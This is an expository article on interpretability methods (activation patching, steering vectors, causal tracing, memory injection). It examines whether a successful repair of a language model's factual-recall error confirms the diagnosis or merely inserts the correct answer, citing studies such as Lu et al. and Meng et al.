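# When Patching or Steering a Language Model Inserts the Correct Answer Instead of Repairing Factual Recall

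## How patching and steering are used to correct a wrong factual answer

Activation patching overwrites part of a language model's internal state while it runs, and steering adds a vector to that state. Interpretability researchers use both to test explanations of factual errors. Suppose a model names the wrong city for a famous building, and a researcher suspects that some piece of information never reached the place where the model forms its answer. The researcher runs the model again, supplying that information by patching or steering. Even if the model then names the right city, the suspicion may be wrong, because the supplied state or vector might already have contained the city's name.

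A model can give a wrong answer even when it has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them with subject and object reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them unless they generated intermediate reasoning first. An error on an encoded fact is a recall failure, which researchers try to explain with repair experiments.

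### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (Llama 3.1 8B, a common test model, has 32). Each layer contains an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions through many heads that work in parallel, each reading from the vectors at earlier tokens and writing a result at the current one. The MLP then processes each position separately, and much research treats MLPs as the main store of facts.

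Neither part replaces the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it, so that the vector x at token i after layer l is

x_i^l = x_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + m_i^l

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer writes there persists until another layer actively deletes it, which matters a great deal for patching: an answer that enters the stream halfway up can ride to the top with little further work.

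The model's final matrix converts the vector at the last token into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

Because all layers write into the same stream, a researcher can apply the final matrix to a state from the middle of the model and see which tokens rank highest. This method is called the logit lens. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, used it on Llama-3.2-3B with factual questions in languages other than English. When the model answered correctly, the English word for the answer ranked first around layer 21, and the word in the question's language overtook it only in the last layers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is less reliable in early layers.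 It can also miss an answer that the state holds in a form the final matrix does not pick up, so failing to find an answer with the lens is weak evidence that the answer is absent.

### How a model recalls a fact

The usual account of recall comes largely from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple", the subject is Beats Music and the relation is ownership. Early MLP layers add facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then moves to the final position of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention heads at that position use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

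Geva and colleagues reached this conclusion mostly by disrupting the model's computation. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the effect at earlier layers. They also applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and found that close to half of the top 50 tokens were plausible attributes of the subject, judged by whether Wikipedia passages about the subject mention them. They found extraction by attention heads in about 70% of predictions.

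Later work has kept this outline but complicated its details. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still call it the canonical picture, but note that several mechanisms add up to produce the answer. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early attention contributes more than the MLP layers in models based on Qwen. For facts that depend on a date, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) describes two parallel routes. One runs through the subject's last token, and in the other the final position reads the date directly.

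Redundancy in factual recall is the complication that matters most for repairs. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the answer becomes available. The set typically contained several layers, often with gaps between them. For 80.1% of facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B, they found a second, deeper set that would also work. A patch can therefore restore an answer through a path that the model would not have used without the patch. Hochman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether ordinary runs ever use the deeper paths.

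This account rests on questions that the models answered correctly, since Geva and colleagues, Choe and colleagues, and Hochman and colleagues all kept only correct predictions. It has solid support as a description of successful recall, but it is still a hypothesis about why models make errors, for example because the relation never arrived or the subject's vector lacked the needed attribute. Patching is one of the few ways to test that hypothesis.

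### One patch, step by step

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A model that recalls both facts completes the prompts with "Rome" and "Paris".

1. Record. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and save one internal state, for example the residual stream at the last token of "Colosseum" after layer 10. This is the donor run.
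2. Rerun. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and note the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Overwrite. Run the Louvre prompt once more, and when the computation reaches layer 10, replace the state at the last token of "Louvre" with the saved one. The later layers carry on from there. This is the recipient run.
4. Read the output. See how far the logits have moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".

The researcher then repeats the procedure at other layers and positions, which gives a map of where the substitution has an effect.

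Researchers usually call the Colosseum run the clean run and the unpatched Louvre run the corrupted run. These labels mean only that "Rome" is the answer to restore and that the Louvre prompt serves as a damaged version of the Colosseum prompt. "Paris" is the correct answer for the Louvre, so a fully successful patch makes the model wrongly place the Louvre in Rome.

To measure partial success, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend a normalised logit difference. Let m be the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of its rival. The recovery score is

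R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

In an invented example, the clean run gives "Rome" a logit of 15 and "Paris" 11, so m_clean = 4. The corrupted run gives them 10 and 13, so m_corrupted = −3. After the patch, the logits are 13 and 11.8, so m_patched = 1.2. Then R = (1.2 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.6, which means the patch closed 60% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. The score is negative when the patch pushes the model further from the clean answer.

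A high score can also result from a faulty patch. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports scores of about 1 at every layer of StableLM-2 1.6B, even the earliest, and an average of 1.38 on control items. The paper treats these scores as evidence that the code for that model applies an invalid patch, because restoring one early layer cannot supply all the later computation.

### Steering vectors

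Steering adds something to the residual stream where patching overwrites it. The usual recipe needs two sets of prompts, A and B, that differ in the property of interest. The researcher averages the model's state h at layer l over each set and subtracts one average from the other:

v^l = (1/|A|) Σ_(p in A) h_p^l − (1/|B|) Σ_(p in B) h_p^l

Steering uses a vector v^l, the difference between the model's average hidden states at layer l on two sets of prompts. Averaging tends to cancel details specific to single prompts, leaving what distinguishes the two sets. In a new run, the vector is added to the hidden state h^l, giving h^l + αv^l, where the number α sets the strength.

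Lu and colleagues built such a vector to address a failure in translation. In 21.7% of the model's errors, the logit lens showed the right answer in English in the middle layers, but the model failed to produce the matching word in the language of the question. It did much better when asked directly to translate the same words. So they took translation prompts as set A and factual questions as set B, and added the difference at the final token in layer 21. Among cases with a correct English answer in the middle layers, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.56% to 67.74%.

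The information in a vector depends on the two sets used to make it. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) pairs the candidate answer that the model prefers in English with the one it prefers in the target language. A vector made from answers could plausibly hold more information about those answers than a vector made from two kinds of task.

### Errors on purpose and errors unaided

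In the Louvre example, the researcher created the "error" by swapping the subject. Causal tracing, an influential variant, creates it by adding random noise to the subject's vectors. In both cases the model can answer the original question, and a successful patch shows where the information the researcher removed can be put back. This helps map how the model recalls facts, but it doesn't explain why a model fails on an unaltered question, and only that kind of failure can be a real recall failure.

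When a model makes a factual error on its own, the researcher has no ready-made clean run to patch from. The researcher has to get a correct answer from the same model some other way, and that method can put the answer into the donor state, the activations that are copied. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used repeated sampling. Of 61 prompts run 20 times each on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, 27 produced both correct and false continuations. Copying a state from a correct run into a false run of the same prompt corrected 33.3% of 24 trials at the best layer, compared with 10.4% for sampling again.

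That design has the advantage of removing any difference in wording between donor and recipient. But two runs of the same prompt are identical until the model samples its first token, and Akarlar patched at the next step, when the donor run had already begun a correct continuation. The patch may therefore have inserted part of the answer. The 33.3% is also the result for the best of 28 layers, and the average across all 28 was 16.0%.

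### Three explanations of a successful repair

Suppose that a patch or a vector does turn a wrong answer into the right one. At least three things could have happened.

In answer insertion, the supplied state already contains the answer, or an intermediate result that determines it, and the remaining layers only read it out. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) may describe a case of this. In the donor run, the model works through a question in writing, and in the recipient run it has to answer the same question directly. The patch copies a state from some point in the written reasoning into the recipient run's final position. If the reasoning has already reached its result by that point, the state may contain the solution, in which case the patch would work whatever caused the original error. A state from the opening words might contain something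 less specific, such as a way of approaching the problem.

In mechanism repair, the intervention supplies a missing condition, and the model then retrieves the answer using the subject in the recipient prompt. The best candidate is another vector from Lu and colleagues. In 78.3% of the model's errors, the right English answer never appeared in the middle layers. The relation word, such as "religion" in a question about Thailand's main religion, also reached the final position less often than with English prompts (32.65% of cases at layer 16, against 43.30%). Lu and colleagues averaged the model's states over many questions, each preceded by five worked examples, and injected the average at layer 3. Both the relation and the correct English answer then appeared more often. One average taken over ten relations and five languages can hardly contain the specific answer for each subject, such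 as Buddhism for Thailand, so the model presumably retrieved those answers from its own stored knowledge. The average could still favour answers that are common across the set.

The remaining possibility is generic disruption, meaning that any disturbance of that size at that place would have moved the model off its wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such a disturbance can raise the logit difference. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high score, and a patch that damages the model indiscriminately pulls that score down. In the worked example, if "Rome" stays at 10 while "Paris" falls from 13 to 8.8, m_patched is again 1.2 and R is again 0.6, even though the score for "Rome" has not risen and a third city may now be the model's top choice. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of the individual answers.

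Answer insertion works equally well whatever caused the error, so its success cannot identify the cause. The model may never have learned the fact, it may have lost the relation during processing, or it may have failed to extract the answer at the last step. In each case, inserting a state that contains "Rome" makes the model output "Rome". The cause matters because, as Calderon and colleagues point out, missing facts require larger models or broader training data, while failed recall requires changes after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

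A working fix can't depend on the correct answer, because nobody has it when a user asks the question. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) show how much difference having the answer can make in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, using text instead of internal states. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens, while a random first token made accuracy worse. They call the method a probe that can't be deployed, because the cue comes from the correct answer. They gained little by searching over possible first characters without using the answer, because the models ranked their own wrong start higher.

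Generic disruption is no better as a remedy, since it will presumably change right answers as well as wrong ones, and the user cannot tell which questions need it. Lu and colleagues' vectors do meet the requirement, because they computed them once from training questions and applied them to new ones. Using both vectors together raised accuracy by 19.04 percentage points on average across languages, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, with no intervention, raised accuracy even more.

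## The case that a successful repair confirms the diagnosis

The main reason to take a successful repair as confirmation is that a specific diagnosis leads to a prediction that could easily turn out false. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model names the wrong religion for Thailand because the relation never reached the final position. Supplying the relation there should then restore the right answer, but it should not help if the model failed for some other reason. Even a small model has thousands of internal states that a researcher could change, and most changes would presumably do nothing useful, so the one change that follows from the diagnosis is unlikely to work by luck.

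Intervening on a model gives stronger evidence than the usual alternative, which is to train a classifier to detect some piece of information in the model's internal states. The classifier may succeed even if the model never uses that information, while a successful intervention at least shows an effect on the output. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe the reasoning behind such interventions as a template and cite 17 works that roughly follow it. In this template, researchers choose a location by some heuristic, record the states there, edit them, and count a fitting change in behaviour as evidence for the location.

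How much evidence a success provides depends on two probabilities:

odds after success = odds before × P(success | diagnosis right) / P(success | diagnosis wrong)

If a repair would work 90% of the time when the diagnosis is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, a success multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is right by nine. If the repair would work 90% of the time either way, a success is no evidence for the diagnosis. So defenders of a repair have to show both that it works and that it would probably have failed if their diagnosis were wrong.

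A failed repair is harder to interpret, since the researcher may have picked the wrong layer or intervention strength. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) notes that the failed attempts in its own search for a local fault rule out only the interventions tested.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known application of this reasoning to factual recall, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They took 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which continues with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the subject's vectors before the first layer. The noise was three times as large as the normal variation between tokens, and it cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They reran the noised prompt many times, each time restoring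 one internal state from the run without noise and recording how far the probability recovered.

Restoration worked at the subject's last token in the middle layers, called the early site, and at the final position in the last layers, called the late site. Restoring one state at the early site, in layer 15, raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise.

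Meng and colleagues called the late site "unsurprising" and based their claim about where facts are stored on the early site. They noted in an appendix that restoring the last state at the final position naturally restores the whole original score. The model computes its output from that state alone, so patching it only inserts the answer.

To test what the early site does, they also repeated the restoration with the MLP outputs at the subject's last token frozen at their noised values. States restored in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those restored higher up mostly kept it. A natural reading is that a low-layer state identifies the subject but doesn't yet contain the answer, which the MLP layers still have to look up, while a higher-layer state already contains the result. If so, a patch at this token gradually changes from supplying the subject to supplying the answer as it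 is applied at higher layers.

Meng and colleagues concluded from these traces that MLP layers in the middle of the model store facts about the subject. To confirm this, they used a method they called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to change the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model would output a new claim, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when they targeted the subject's last token in the middle layers, and the effect peaked at the 18th layer, close to the early site in the traces. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

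### Why success at a location proved weak evidence

Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL, but instead of adding noise they swapped the subject for another one, as in the Colosseum and Louvre example, using 145 pairs of prompts. The peak at the early site was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap, and the clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared with a swap.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Some attention heads in GPT-2 small normally attend mainly to the correct name, Mary, with an average weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", those heads divided their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). When they swapped the name instead,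 the heads still attended mainly to one name, but the roles of the two names were reversed. They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

They also found that patching several neighbouring MLP layers together, as Meng and colleagues did in their MLP traces, gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Part of the early site's prominence therefore seems to come from patching layers together.

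A more serious problem for the step from tracing to editing is that tracing results barely predicted edit success. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each of them at several layers. If an edit works because it hits the place where the model stores the fact, it should work best where tracing finds a strong effect for that fact. But at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

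Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, which hid the mismatch. Edits scored 99% on average at layer 6, but they also scored above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When an edit works at nearly every layer, its success at layer 6 is almost no evidence that layer 6 holds the fact. Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as informative about where factual information travels during a run. They object to using edits to confirm what tracing finds, since the best place to change an answer is a separate question.

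Wang and Veitch found the same problem in a case where a control seemed to have ruled it out. Earlier work had picked 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as the place where the model represents truthfulness. Adding a vector at those heads made answers more truthful, while adding vectors at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But those vectors were averages, and when Wang and Veitch trained the edits to favour truthful answers, random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads they picked at random, five worked as well as training the whole model.

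A vector fitted to produce the right outputs can probably do so from almost any location in the model. A plain average is much less likely to do this because nobody adjusted it towards particular outputs, so its success needs more explanation.

### Two diagnoses for one model

The multilingual study by Lu and colleagues gives stronger support than causal tracing to the view that a successful repair confirms the diagnosis. The model made the errors on its own, the diagnosis separated two kinds of failure, and the researchers tuned only the layer and strength of the vectors, which were plain averages.

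Their dataset has 2,862 entries, which state 477 facts in each of six languages (English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish). The facts cover ten relations, such as a country's currency, a musician's instrument and the colour of an object. OpenAI's o1 model drafted them and the researchers checked them by hand. Llama-3.2-3B completed only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly, which left 1,877 errors.

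The logit lens at layer 21 ranked the correct English answer first in 407 of the 1,877 cases (21.7%). Lu and colleagues attributed these to failed translation and the other 1,470 to failed recall.

The boundary is less clear than this split suggests. By the counts in the paper's appendix, reading the same errors one layer earlier would put 12% of them in the translation group, and reading them at layer 26 would put 51% there. For 123 of the 508 correct answers, no correct English answer ranked first at layer 21. Either the model can recall facts without passing through English, or the lens misses some English answers.

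Other researchers have also found the translation failure. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a base model in which the correct answer ranks high in English but its target-language form stays low. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) places the fault in the final layers, where the model moves from a shared representation to a particular language. This agreement makes the diagnosis more credible, but the repairs differ. *Lost in Multilinguality* bypasses the final layers with a linear shortcut. *PolyFact* retrains the model with a reinforcement-learning method that rewards consistency between languages, after which the target-language answer starts to rise in the early layers. Lu and colleagues add a vector at layer 21. All three repairs improve the answers, so the success of any one can't establish that the part it acts on was at fault.

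### The two vectors and their gains

Lu and colleagues based the translation vector on a comparison between translating and recalling facts. When asked directly to translate an answer, the model was right 56.1% of the time. Both tasks relied on MLP layers 22 to 27, but the average cosine similarity between the two tasks' activity in those layers was only 0.5 (1 would mean the same pattern). They inferred that the model can translate but doesn't fully use that ability when it recalls a fact. The vector is the difference between the model's average states on the two tasks. They tried it at layers 21 to 27 on a separate set of questions and kept layer 21.

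Adding the vector made MLP activity more like that in translation, as the diagnosis predicts. The share of correct intermediate English answers that the model converted rose from 39.56% to 67.74%, averaged equally over five languages. Chinese contributed much of this rise, going from 0% to 67.24%, but the average for the other four languages still rose from about 49% to 68%.

Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "Paris" in English and French, do not explain the gain either. Fewer than a fifth of the French and Spanish items have such answers, and when Lu and colleagues removed those items, they still found a rise from 49.23% to 65.90%.

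The recall vector addresses the larger group of errors. It is an average of final-token states over training questions, each presented with five worked examples. Among layers 0 to 5 and strengths 1 to 5, the best setting was layer 3 at strength 2. On non-English test questions, the share with a correct English answer in the middle layers rose from 29.32% to 51.64%.

The appendix gives accuracy on the test questions for each language, in per cent:

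| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.39 | 24.70 | 36.25 | 41.83 |
| Japanese | 6.45 | 19.49 | 31.45 | 33.87 |
| Korean | 10.48 | 24.19 | 29.03 | 29.03 |
| French | 46.40 | 47.20 | 46.00 | 48.40 |
| Spanish | 36.16 | 41.20 | 54.00 | 52.80 |
| English | 61.29 | 58.87 | 72.18 | 63.71 |

The gains from both vectors together are slightly larger here than in the paper's headline figures. Most of the improvement is in the three languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

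### Why an averaged vector is a poor carrier of answers

Lu and colleagues add the same recall vector to every question. If it contained "Buddhism", it would push the model towards Buddhism for Kazakhstan as well as for Thailand, and any gain on one question would come with a loss on another. The difference between the model's answers for the two countries must therefore come from the prompts. Averaging over the 962 training items also dilutes each answer. A single prompt contributes about a thousandth of the vector, although answers that recur across prompts contribute more.

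The recall vector comes from layer 3, which is also evidence against answer insertion. Lu and colleagues blocked attention at different depths and found that information about the subject and the relation reaches the final position in layers 10 to 20. The runs that supplied the average had therefore probably not yet retrieved the answers to their own questions by layer 3. However, the worked examples contain answers, and early attention could pick up some of them. One prompt about religions, for example, lists Islam twice, then Catholic, Buddhism and Shinto.

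The translation vector comes from a layer where answers are often present. Both of its averages involve the same set of answers, so subtracting one from the other should remove much of the answer information. Some will remain, because every translation prompt states the English answer, while the model had found it by layer 21 in only a third of the factual questions.

Several tests on held-out material support the view that the vectors work without carrying specific answers:

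- **New facts.** The researchers built the vectors from 40% of the data, tuned them on 10% and tested on the remaining half. This is the weakest of these tests, because many countries share a religion and many objects share a colour, so a new fact often has an old answer.
- **New relations.** They built the vectors from some relations and tested them on others. The vectors still clearly beat a baseline that prompts the model to translate the question into English, answer it and translate back, and they were competitive with fine-tuning. Some relations do share answers, however: a country's official language and the language of a book can both be French.
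- **A new dataset.** On a benchmark called KLAR, with 2,619 facts and 20 relations, the two vectors improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 languages evaluated, including several that the original data did not cover. The gain was 36.5 points in Japanese and 29.5 in Chinese.

The method also improved accuracy in most languages on a second model, Qwen-2.5-3B.

Lu and colleagues report a further comparison, only in footnotes, that may be more telling. They also built a separate recall vector for each relation and a separate translation vector for each language. A vector made only from questions about religion should hold far more information about religions than one made from all ten relations. If the vectors worked by supplying that information, the specialised ones should have done better than the general ones, but they performed about as well. The same reasoning suggests that the translation vector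 does not work by supplying the identity of the target language.

The translation vector could still carry something less specific than an answer. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2025) reports that the state at the last token encodes both the language of the question and what to extract from the subject, much like a function vector, which makes a model perform a particular task. An average of such states could keep whatever the questions have in common, such as the need for a short answer next. As some evidence of this, the top word under the logit lens was often nonsense such as "WHAT" before Lu and colleagues added the translation vector, and a sensible candidate such as "mammals" afterwards. The complete failure in Chinese might also have been a problem with the form of the answer, since the translation prompts all call for a bare word.

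Suppose that for Thailand a model gives a filler word a logit of 12, "Buddhism" 11 and "Islam" 9, and that for Kazakhstan the logits for the two religions are swapped. A vector whose only effect is to lower the logits of filler words by 2 corrects both answers. The choice of religion still comes from the model's own stored knowledge, so the vector doesn't insert the answer. But the repair doesn't confirm that the model had failed to recall the fact or to translate it.

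### Whether the gains match the diagnosis

If the two diagnoses are right, each vector should repair its own kind of failure and do little where that failure is absent. The translation vector roughly fits this prediction. It helped most in languages where conversion had been poor, and hardly at all in French, where conversion was already 72%. In English, where there is nothing to translate, accuracy fell slightly.

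The recall vector's results fit the diagnosis less well. Lu and colleagues proposed that non-English questions fail to engage the recall mechanism that English questions use, yet the vector also raised accuracy on English questions by almost 11 points. Some of its benefit must therefore come from something else, perhaps the general advantage of having seen worked examples. The recall vector also raised the average conversion rate to 61.07%, a gain about three-quarters as large as that from the vector designed to improve conversion. The comparison is not exact, because the recall vector also changes which questions have a correct English answer to convert.

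The combined result also suggests that the two vectors partly fix the same thing. Averaged over the non-English questions, the translation vector alone added 11.4 points to accuracy, the recall vector alone added 19.3, and both together added 21.2. If recall and translation were separate steps in a chain, repairing both should add more than the 30.7-point sum of the two gains, since better recall gives the translation step more correct answers to work on. Lu and colleagues report no test with a random vector of equal size, which would have shown how much of the gain any disturbance could produce.

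Their best evidence for the recall diagnosis comes from disabling attention heads. For each relation, they found the five heads that mattered most when the model answered correctly in English, then disabled them during non-English questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions the model had answered correctly. When the model had failed to find the English answer, disabling the heads had little or no effect on the scores of the right answer and the answer it preferred. The heads were therefore contributing almost nothing to those errors, which matches the diagnosis. After the researchers added the recall vector, disabling the same heads hurt performance again.

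This result is hard to reconcile with answer insertion, because a vector that already contained the answers should have worked without those heads. It is weaker evidence that the idle heads caused the original errors. If the vector only signaled that a short factual answer should follow, the heads would also start to matter, because the model would now be answering the question.

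## The case that a successful repair may only deliver the answer

Lu and colleagues' vectors average over hundreds of prompts, so they are poorly suited to carrying any single answer. Most patches instead copy a state from one run in which the model answers correctly, and by the end of that run the state must hold the answer. Such a patch may succeed by inserting the answer itself or an intermediate result that determines it. A learned patch may also affect the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

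### Patches that must succeed

The model computes its output from a single vector, the residual stream at the final position N after the last layer L. It normalises this vector and multiplies it by the output matrix W:

logits = W · norm(x_N^L)

Nothing else in the run enters the formula. If a researcher replaces x_N^L with the donor's state, the logits become the donor's logits. Then m_patched = m_clean, and

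R = (m_clean − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = 1

This holds for any weights, even random ones, and the donor prompt doesn't have to resemble the recipient prompt. Patching in the last state from "The capital of Italy is" would make the model answer "Rome" to any question. Because the patch succeeds whatever caused the original failure, its success is not evidence for any diagnosis of that failure.

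The same reasoning applies to larger sets of states. Suppose the two prompts have the same length and differ in only one token, "Colosseum" or "Louvre" (real models may split these names into several tokens). If every path from that token to the output passes through a set of states, then patching the whole set must give R = 1. When we trace the output back through the computation, stopping at patched states, every branch ends either at a patched state, which has its donor value, or at a token that is the same in both prompts. The model therefore computes its output from the same values as in the donor run.

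The states at "Louvre", "is" and "in" after any single layer, for example layer 10, form such a set. The state at "Louvre" after layer 10 does not form one by itself, because the states at "is" and "in" may already contain information about the Louvre.

At the opposite extreme, the researcher can patch the altered token before the first layer. Patching that one vector is enough because no other position has read from it yet. R is again 1, but the patch has only undone the change to the prompt. Replacing the vector for "Louvre" with the vector for "Colosseum" has the same effect as typing "Colosseum", and the model still has to recall the city. A perfect recovery score is therefore guaranteed both when the patch supplies the answer and when the model still has to recall it.

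Between these extremes, success depends on which paths matter in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the head's output doesn't help, because the neuron's input still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output repairs the answer completely, although nothing was wrong with the neuron. The model computed that output in the donor run, where everything before the neuron was clean.

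Factual recall probably has a similar structure at the final position. In the account by Geva and colleagues, attention heads in the upper layers move the answer from the subject's vector to the final position. After that, the state at the final position is nearly a complete set by itself. The recovery score should then climb towards 1 in the upper layers whatever caused the error, so a rising curve in a layer-by-layer sweep is not evidence for any particular diagnosis.

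### The direct and computed parts of an effect

For patches at the final position, a researcher can work out how much of the effect needed no further computation. Let h be the recipient's state after some layer, h′ the donor's state, and d = h′ − h the difference that the patch adds. Let u be the row of the output matrix for "Rome" minus the row for "Paris". Normalisation divides the final state by a number s that depends on its size (its other fixed operations can be absorbed into u). Every layer adds to the residual stream, so d remains in the sum all the way to the top. Holding s at its value in the unpatched run gives

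direct part = u · d / s

computed part = (m_patched − m_corrupted) − direct part

The direct part is how much the margin would change if all later layers produced the same outputs as before. The computed part comes from changes in those outputs and any change in s.

Take the earlier invented example, where a patch raised the margin from −3 to 1.2, a gain of 4.2 that gave R = 0.6. Suppose that vectors have only three numbers, that u = (1, −2, 2) and that s = 4. Two different patches could both produce this gain:

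| Patch | d | u · d | Direct part | Computed part | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 24 | (6, −3, 1) | 14 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layer 8 | (2, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

The two patches have the same recovery score, but the patch at layer 24 mostly adds "Rome" to the output, while the patch at layer 8 has no effect until later layers process it.

A large direct part is good evidence of answer insertion. A large computed part is weaker evidence against it, because the later layers may only be converting an answer that the patch already contains in another form, such as an English word when the question is in Japanese.

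The split is also uninformative for patches at the subject's tokens. The model predicts the next token from the final position only, so a patch at any other position has a direct part of zero, even if the patched state already contains the answer and a single attention head copies it to the final position. The early site that Meng and colleagues found with causal tracing is at such a position.

### Injecting the missing step of a two-step question

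Some interventions insert information that determines the answer without stating it. Suppose a model has to complete a prompt with the name of the country near the world's largest coral reef system. The model has to identify the Great Barrier Reef and then recall that it lies off Australia. Researchers call the Great Barrier Reef the bridge entity because it links the two steps.

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, proposed that models fail on such prompts because they don't recall the bridge entity. To test this, they took the entity's name from a matching one-step prompt, "The Great Barrier Reef is located off the coast of", and inserted it into the two-step run. They split the name into tokens, added together the output-matrix vectors w_i of those tokens, and added the sum to the attention output a of one layer:

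a_new = a + τ Σ_i w_i

The number τ sets the strength. In the reef example, the injection raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

They tried every layer, with strengths from 1 to 15, on two small models, GPT2-Small and GPT2-Large. They used two sets of prompts, one with 106 handwritten pairs and one with 1,000 pairs generated from templates. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer without an injection and the average increase at the best layer and strength.

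| Model and prompts | Two-step prompt | One-step prompt | Increase from injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small, handwritten | 8.7% | 15.7% | 45% |
| GPT2-Large, handwritten | 15.7% | 28% | 68% |
| GPT2-Small, generated | 0.086% | 0.07% | 424% |
| GPT2-Large, generated | 0.2% | 0.23% | 204% |

The increases are relative and averaged over prompts, excluding outliers. An answer can remain unlikely even after a large relative increase. For the prompt "The God of Thunder is the son of", injecting "Thor" raised the probability of "Odin" from 0.84% to 3.37%.

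The results on the handwritten prompts fit the diagnosis of a missing bridge entity fairly well. Naming the entity in the prompt raises the average probability of the right answer by about 80%, and injecting it raises the probability somewhat less. On the generated prompts, GPT2-Small gives the right answer no more probability when the prompt names the bridge entity than when it doesn't, so a missing bridge entity can't be the main problem. Yet the injection has its largest effect on these prompts, so it apparently isn't just restoring the step that the model had missed.

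Sakarvadia and colleagues also injected common English words at the same layer and strength. On the handwritten prompts, these words lowered the probability of the right answer by 4% to 10% on average, so generic disruption is an unlikely explanation there. On the generated prompts, however, random words raised that probability by 4% to 18% in GPT2-Large. The control also can't show whether the model completed the second step or relied on a loose association, such as one between reefs and Australia, because a common word differs from the bridge entity in many ways.

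A later test by another group suggests that association plays a part. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, applied memory injection to LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B, searching for the best layer in each. In LLaMA-2, the injection raised the probability of the correct answer by 221% on the intended question, and raised the probability of that same answer by 2,672% on unrelated questions, where it was wrong. The starting probability on unrelated questions was only 0.3%, which inflates the second figure, but the injection clearly promoted the answer regardless of the question.

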